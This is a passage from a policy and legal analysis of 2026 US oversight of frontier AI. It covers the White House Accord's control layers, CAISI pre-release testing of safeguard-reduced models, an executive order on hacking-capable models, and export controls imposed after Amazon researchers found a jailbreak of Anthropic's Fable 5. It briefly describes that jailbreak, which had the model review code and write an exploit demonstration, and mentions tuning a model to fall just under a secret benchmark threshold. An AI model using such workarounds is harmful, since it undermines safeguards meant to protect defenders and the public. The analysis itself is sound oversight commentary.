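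In May 2026, the White House invited five developers to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that it invited them on a Wednesday for a ceremony the next afternoon, and that Trump called it off when some executives were already in the air. The order was directed at federal agencies, so the companies would have promised nothing by attending. The public knows about the text of that version only from a leak. The revised order, which Trump signed on 2 June, cut the period for which developers could give the government early access from 90 days or more to a maximum of 30.

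The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework for these reviews, and on 4 August they briefed the companies on it privately. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of smaller companies attended, according to unnamed sources cited in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) adds Google. An official said the framework had been finished on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but Forlini described what the companies reviewed as a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, so they were poorly placed to negotiate over them.

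The White House published nothing afterwards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Five weeks later 28 organisations signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked Trump to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that seldom supports the same causes. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for security. But they complained that secrecy favours the largest developers, since a small company that was never briefed cannot prepare for a review, and that Congress was trying to write a law on the same subject without seeing the rules already in use.

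There is a case for a closed briefing on how to find flaws in software that hospitals and banks still run. It is much harder to justify secrecy about who may take part, or what a company must do and by when. A rival would also need those details to know what others had agreed to.

### The Accord of September 2026

Trump gave the next gathering more publicity. On 29 September he and House Speaker Mike Johnson met technology executives at the White House, and that evening he posted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on his social media site. Trump had signed it along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, though both had signed the 2023 pledges.

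The text is about a page long, followed by a page of signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology, and agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls, which monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or getting into technical systems "in unintended ways".
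2. An internal team, which makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a developer tests its agents on a network with no route to the internet. The barrier, and the alarm that sounds if an agent gets through it, are internal controls. The internal team would test the barrier and check that somebody answers the alarm. The outside auditor would independently repeat some of those checks, and the board committee would hear about any failure and make sure the company fixed it. The arrangement is designed to catch the kind of lapse that preceded the Hugging Face breach.

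But the auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass. An auditor could confirm that an alarm works without asking whether the company should have been running the experiment. The reports go to the company's own board, and nothing in the four layers requires the company to show them to the government, its rivals or the public. By contrast, the evaluators that Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier would be able to report incidents.

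The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which adds that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The meetings could be the most useful part of the Accord, because phrases such as "robust internal controls" mean little until somebody defines them, and six companies working separately would probably define them differently. But the text leaves open who will call the meetings and whether anyone else may attend.

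The original Accord has no firm deadlines and no clear consequences for a company that does not comply, as The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes. It also names nobody to enforce it. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said he would choose someone to oversee it, with a committee of about ten people to watch over the whole effort. Amodei told reporters the same day that the mechanism for handling the risks was "still under discussion". The signatories said that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, and that they were committed to them either way.

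Zuckerberg welcomed the Accord as a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. The Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps or had previously promised to. For those companies, the Accord mainly adds a public statement that would be awkward to disown.

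Scores on the 2023 commitments give some idea of what to expect. Five of the Accord's six signatories were in Wang and colleagues' study, where they averaged 71 per cent, well above the other companies. The sixth, xAI, never signed the 2023 commitments. But the five scored well largely on things they chose to publish, and the Accord's second, third and fourth layers all operate inside the company, so those layers would be hard to score in a repeat of the study that used only public evidence.

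### The dates agreed in December

The Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its leaders met representatives of the six signatories, and the White House issued a statement with the dates that the Accord had lacked. CNA, the Singaporean news network, and The News International give them as follows:

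| By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place |
| Hire an external auditor | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord |
| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | |
| Draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity | |

The meeting also covered the encryption that protects banking and private messages, after reports of an AI breakthrough had raised fears about it. The officials and companies jointly repeated the government's view that recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

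The dates make the Accord easier for outsiders to check. After New Year, any of the six companies that cannot name its auditor will have missed a deadline it agreed to in public. Semafor wrote that the meeting added heft to the agreement but still called it nonbinding, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that announces a safety process and then ignores it may also face a claim under consumer protection law.

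But each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so for that month the auditor may have no settled standards to audit against. The News International reports that the companies will set these standards themselves, in which case six different sets would meet the deadline. The timetable gives no date for a first audit or for publishing one. The White House promised only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January.

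All six will probably hire auditors on time, or close to it, because an auditor costs very little compared with delaying a model. The harder test will come when an auditor finds a fault in a model that is ready to sell. The Accord gives the auditor no power to delay the release, and the government promised no penalty if the company goes ahead.

### When advice to the government must be public

A White House that wants regular advice from the companies must take account of the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress passed it because officials relied on hundreds of outside panels, often with industry members, whose work outsiders could not follow. The act applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to get advice or recommendations, and at least one member is not a federal officer or employee. The government must then file a charter for the group and balance its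 membership among different points of view. It must announce meetings in advance in the Federal Register, its official journal, normally let the public attend, and keep minutes. It may close a meeting for reasons such as protecting classified information or trade secrets, but it must explain why in writing.

A group of executives does not become an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act just by meeting with officials. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a dispute about Hillary Clinton's health care task force, the federal appeals court in Washington looked for an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. The rules under the act also exclude meetings at which officials ask people for their individual opinions or only exchange information with them.

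One-off meetings therefore avoid the act fairly easily. In May 2023 the four chief executives could each speak for their own company. At the signings, the companies made promises about their own conduct rather than advising the government on its conduct. In August 2026 officials had already written the framework they described to the companies. If they had asked for the companies' joint recommendations on it, it would have been less clear whether the act applied.

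The December meeting came closer to making the companies an advisory committee, because it involved the same six companies and had a defined purpose and a timetable that implies further meetings. It probably didn't make them one, since the companies were again making commitments of their own. If the task force asked the six to agree on standards and recommend them for federal use, a challenger would have a much better argument that they had become an advisory committee.

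The task force itself can consult the companies privately as long as its members are all federal officials. The same appeals court decided a similar case, *In re Cheney* (2005), in which two campaign groups claimed that energy lobbyists had effectively become members of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. The court held that an outsider counts as a member only if they have a vote or a veto over the committee's decisions, so an executive could attend every meeting and persuade everyone present without triggering the act.

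The companies' own standards meetings would not normally count either, even if officials read the results with care. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the government did not "utilize", in the act's sense, a private lawyers' committee that the department regularly consulted about candidates for judgeships. Later courts have generally asked whether the government manages or controls a group.

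Congress has also written exceptions for security work. The Homeland Security secretary can exempt an advisory committee by publishing a notice of its purpose and members, so Mayorkas could give his board a fixed membership without opening its meetings. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt a committee that his office sets up or uses, if he decides that national security prevents it from complying. Clayton holds that post, so he might be able to create a private standing panel of AI executives, although the exception may not cover a White House panel.

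These rules make private, occasional meetings the easiest kind to arrange, and a standing public body the hardest. Companies would probably be less frank about a security failure in front of an audience, so some privacy is worth having. But private, occasional meetings also escape the act's requirement of balance, so no rule obliges officials to invite a small developer, a hospital or a critic. The act does cover one of the task force's sources of advice, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that must ordinarily meet in public. The task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the council at its October meeting.

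## Testing models before release by agreement

A developer can sign a testing agreement with a government office without involving its competitors, and let the office's staff examine new models before the public can use them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two such agreements on 29 August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release, and study with the company how to measure and reduce their risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that these memoranda are not legally binding.

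Under Trump the institute became CAISI, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The agreements survived the change of president. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

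### What the developer hands over and what it gets back

Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A finished model may refuse to attack a hospital's network, and testers can't tell from the refusal whether it could. They can use the versions with weaker or no safeguards to find out what the model can do, then test the version meant for sale to see how easily someone might persuade it to comply.

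CAISI's staff do much of the testing. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. The 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

The developer hears about weaknesses and possible improvements. In 2024 the institute planned to prepare this feedback with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The company then decides whether to fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions a power to stop a release, and a non-binding memorandum could not create one.

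CAISI's testing of Anthropic's Fable 5 model supplied evidence, but the pressure to act on it came from export controls. After the Commerce Department used those controls to take the model out of public use in June, Anthropic retrained a classifier, a program that screens for misuse. CAISI checked that the classifier blocked the technique in question in more than 99 per cent of attempts, and the model returned on 1 July, Techopedia reports.

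Because each agreement is between one company and the government, it does little to reassure that company's rivals. NIST announced in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but did not list them. The announcement also does not mention Meta or Nvidia, which both signed the Accord later. A list of the models CAISI had examined would have helped competitors, even without the results.

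### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a separate process for models that are very good at hacking. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's hacking ability. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only an advisory part.
2. The NSA's director decides where the threshold for a "covered frontier model" lies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
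3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though press accounts often describe them as the wait before public release. Suppose a developer plans to release its model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 March and to the public on 15 March. The government could get access from 30 January, 44 days before the public does. The developer can continue its own safety work during that time.

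The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, so the government could test it before release only under CAISI's broader agreements.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the basis for a licence, but the order's general provisions leave agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the power over exports. Those provisions also state that the order creates no right enforceable in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order.

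On the day of signing, the White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models, and said such oversight would be an overreach that would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the order was a step in the right direction. He welcomed that it was voluntary but found parts of it vague. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans, and says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

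Accounts conflict on the longer period in the May draft. SiliconANGLE reports at least 90 days. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, based on a leaked copy, says that companies could voluntarily give access for up to 90 days before wider release. Gizmodo had the text, so its version is probably more accurate, which would mean that both the draft and the final order set a maximum. The cut from 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it looks. If the 90 days were counted back from wider release, they included any time that trusted partners had with the model, which the final order's 30 days do not.

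### The framework that nobody published

Officials say they finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Almost everything else outsiders know about it comes from reporters' unnamed sources, mainly in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Question | What the order says | What unnamed sources say about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
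| Are open models included? | It does not mention them | No |
| Who examines a model? | "The Federal Government" | Officials from several offices |
| When? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Within a 30-day review, on a version as close to public release as possible |
| How is the model protected? | Through rules on secrecy, security and insider risk, to be written | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees may use it |
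| Who are the trusted partners? | Those the developer and government select together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

Reports differ on how much say the companies had in the framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but Semafor reported that they had not seen the details by the morning of the 4 August briefing. Both could be true if officials changed the draft after the companies commented. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document at the briefing, so the companies have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Five weeks later, the companies were still unsure how to approach the government, who would see their models and which models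 counted. One source said the definition of a new frontier model amounted to telling companies they would know one when they made it.

The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is the best supported of these details. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported it in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, as did The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, which adds that officials told the companies Chinese open models would be exempt. The order did not require this exclusion, since its threshold depends on what a model can do, not on how the developer distributes it.

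Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, which its developer can still patch or switch off after release. Once an open model is released, the government can test it without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, but it is too late to withdraw the model because people already have copies. Supporters of open models, such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, say they help AI develop and make it more secure. A voluntary American scheme was unlikely to attract Chinese developers, but the administration could have invited American developers of open models to take part without claiming any power over foreign ones.

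### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the government before the framework existed, so officials and the company had to improvise. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy had asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding software flaws. According to TechSpot (2026), the administration also wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

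The limited preview began on 26 June. Sol, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6, had not reached the "critical" level for hacking on the company's own scale. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems, among others.

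Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. OpenAI said only that it had shared the participants' names with officials. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reported that the government had individually approved about 20 partners. CAISI did further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

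A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. This was legally correct, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken to Sam Altman two days before the preview, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of government had tested and approved the model. Lutnick's department had taken Anthropic's models off the market less than two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business, whether or not anyone threatened it.

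The government's influence over the release of GPT-5.6 also went further than the order provides, because it lasted until the public release. Section 3 gives the government a period of access to a model before partners receive it and a joint say in choosing those partners, but no part in deciding when the public gets the model.

The preview delayed public release by a modest 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" that Altman had told employees to expect. The benefit is harder to judge because Axios' account of the clearance doesn't mention any flaws found in the extra tests or any changes OpenAI made as a result. The wait may have given the public only reassurance, but if CAISI did find something serious, other developers could have used the warning.

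A review timed around release would also have missed the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. To catch that kind of danger, testers would need access while a company is still developing a model and using it internally.

### Whether the government has enough testers

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. AP reports that CAISI gets about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two comparisons probably differ in the figure they use for the American budget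 rather than the British one.

The number of models is manageable. There were more than 40 evaluations in the 20 months after the first agreements, or about two a month. By Neil Chilson's count, developers have released models at about the same pace, so if each review took the full 30 days, officials would be reviewing about two models at any time.

But the number of evaluations is a poor measure of their depth. If CAISI spent its whole $10 million on 24 new models a year, it would have roughly $420,000 for each, with nothing left for writing standards or studying foreign models. Agents are more expensive to test. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate them, told AP that checking only the final result can miss a serious mistake made along the way, so a tester has to examine every step an agent took. The NSA and other agencies contribute staff and money outside CAISI's budget, though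 the order focuses their work on hacking.

The British institute also has more public results. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have shared findings privately or in classified form. AISI has no regulatory powers either, which suggests that money and staff can make voluntary testing considerably more useful without a new legal power.

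IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything that Trump's AI plan assigns to it, which is about what Britain seems to spend. Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law would provide $20 million, although he thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. All of these sums are far smaller than the cost of training a frontier model. But Congress controls the budget, so a president who wants much more testing must either persuade Congress to fund it or borrow staff from other agencies.

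Funding would not settle who is in charge of CAISI. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November, NIST's head was filling in. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead CAISI to soften its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and funding. Both effects are plausible, and softened findings would do more damage if CAISI had more influence and funding.

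### Delay, secrecy and choosing winners

*AI Regulation in Development?* (2026), a review by the law firm Haug Partners, says the 30 days may be too long for companies in fierce competition and too short for adequate testing. Officials can reduce the delay by testing while the developer does its own safety work. But they have reportedly asked for models that are nearly ready for release. This ensures that the version they test resembles the one people will use, though it leaves little time to fix it. A developer that learns of a serious flaw on day 25 must miss its launch date or rush a fix. Testing an early version and then briefly rechecking the final one would ease the problem, if CAISI had the staff to do both.

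The exemption for open models makes any delay more uneven, since a company with a closed model may wait a month while a competitor releases an equally capable open one at once. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defends a flexible, voluntary arrangement, arguing that formal regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. His point about obsolescence applies much more to detailed technical tests, which officials would have to keep updating, than to a basic rule about which companies take part.

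Some secrecy protects the tests. A developer that knew the questions on the NSA's benchmark could train a model to score just under the threshold, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But the White House has also withheld the unclassified framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone. The White House may keep unclassified documents private, but that isn't a reason to withhold this one.

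CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In a letter released on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that open findings help other researchers and the field of AI evaluation (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public will not learn the criteria for a review or the reasoning behind its outcome. If a review is secret, other companies also cannot learn from it about failures that their own models might share.

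A more specific worry is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres already do secret work for the government and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision. This would take extra time, but it would provide an outside check without making the benchmark public.

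The complaint about choosing winners concerns both developers and their customers. Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear a private rulebook gives some companies a head start. A small developer whose model is well below the threshold loses nothing by staying out of the agreement, and avoids a wait before release. The secrecy of the rules matters mainly to a developer whose model is close to the threshold.

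A bank or other customer that gets a powerful model early can find and repair flaws in its systems before criminals have the same tool, while those without early access have to wait. Access has to be limited at first for defenders to have any lead, because giving it to everyone would include attackers. But there are no public criteria for choosing who gets early access. The federation recommends that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does and how well it can protect a model. An excluded bank could then show that it met them, although under the order as written it would still have no right to sue.

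## Export controls used to stop a release

In June 2026, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic using a power that does not depend on the developer's consent. The department took the position that a company exports an AI model when it lets foreigners use the model over the internet.

### Licences, deemed exports and is-informed letters

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a foreign recipient. Most American products don't need one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires one for items with both civilian and military uses, depending on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. Congress granted this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the rules are in the Export Administration Regulations.

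The rules cover technical information as well as goods, and information can reach a foreigner without crossing a border. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its office, the regulations treat that as an export to Canada, because she could take home what she has learned. Lawyers call this a deemed export. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign.

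BIS usually creates a control by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. It can act much faster with an is-informed letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item. The requirement takes effect at once. BIS has done this fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025. A chipmaker can comply by holding back certain shipments and keep selling to everyone else.

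### The Anthropic letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and that they had not objected. The company says it had explicit government approval, according to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026).

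On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The White House checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt that it had "proof", an official said in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing any details of the threat.

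Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up for such a service with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Anthropic therefore shut both models down for everyone. Its foreign researchers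 lost access too, which might have kept some of them from helping to fix the problem.

Lutnick then eased the controls in two steps.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person | The same |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff | No change |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

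The organisations on the 26 June list operate or defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Both models were available again on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing. The classifier it had retrained to stop Amazon's technique also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

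Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm had represented a customer that sued over the controls, so it is not neutral, but the missing safeguards matter to any company that depends on such a model.

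### How much the jailbreak gave an attacker

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers bypassed a safeguard, but they disagree about how much that would help an attacker. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Administration officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, as Freifeld reported for Reuters.

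Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which the company said were minor and already known. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to its findings. More than 80 security executives and experts asked for the controls to end.

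If Anthropic's comparison is right, the ban protected very little, because a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese model. But the company compared only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and the technique may have been able to produce more, though officials never published evidence that it could. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers gave the ban little support.

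The government had a case for acting quickly even without certainty. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer argues that it is prudent to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. If a ban proves unnecessary, officials can restore access to the model, whereas they could not undo an attack. This argument weakens with each day of a ban, as officials have more time to check the facts and hospitals, banks and allied governments go longer without a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

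The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote that Amodei would neither fix the jailbreak nor withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may be partly true, since officials told another outlet that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

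### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two grounds that Lutnick claimed:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department temporarily control emerging or foundational technology that is vital to the country's security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item being diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

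The regulation fits the danger Lutnick described, but it applies only to named countries, whereas his letter also covered Canadians and Britons. The law firm calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented. The department could reply that a spy for a listed country can open an account in Toronto, but by that reasoning the list of countries would hardly limit the regulation.

The statute depends less on named countries, but its procedure has raised questions. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that, in their view, section 4817 requires before the department singles out a technology. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether officials had judged them by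 the same standard.

Both grounds also require an export, and it is doubtful that using a model over the internet is one. When a user in Paris types a question, Anthropic's servers work out the answer and send it to France, but the model's weights never leave those servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that giving someone remote access to software is not an export if they receive no underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter, and the cloud computing industry relies on them.

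Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares chatting with a model to receiving ordinary software. Releasing source code, the instructions that programmers write, can be a deemed export, but releasing object code, the version that a computer runs, cannot, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The government could argue that a chat is a deemed export because foreign users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But if the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make releasing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make a chat one.

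*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government a better argument and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. A model's answer explaining how to build one might therefore be an export. This could justify controlling dangerous answers. It would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers, so the legal argument depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

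The Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, passed the House in January 2026 and was still pending when Lutnick acted. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to clarify a power that an agency may already have.

The letter's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom work directly with the weights. It was much weaker for the public, whose access the department had to block to stop the release. After the Supreme Court declined in *Learning Resources* to read "regulate" as authorizing tariffs, the department could not be confident that judges would read "export" as covering a chat with a model.

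### Review inside the government and in court

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. An application from Anthropic would therefore have gone through a broader review than the letter that required Anthropic to apply.

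Kessler denied that the letter was "based on a phone call" and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. Asked whether BIS had analysed the risk itself, he pointed to CAISI. The lack of an interagency review doesn't make the letter unlawful, at least if it rested on the military intelligence rule. But a review would have given other departments a chance to ask whether other models could do the same thing.

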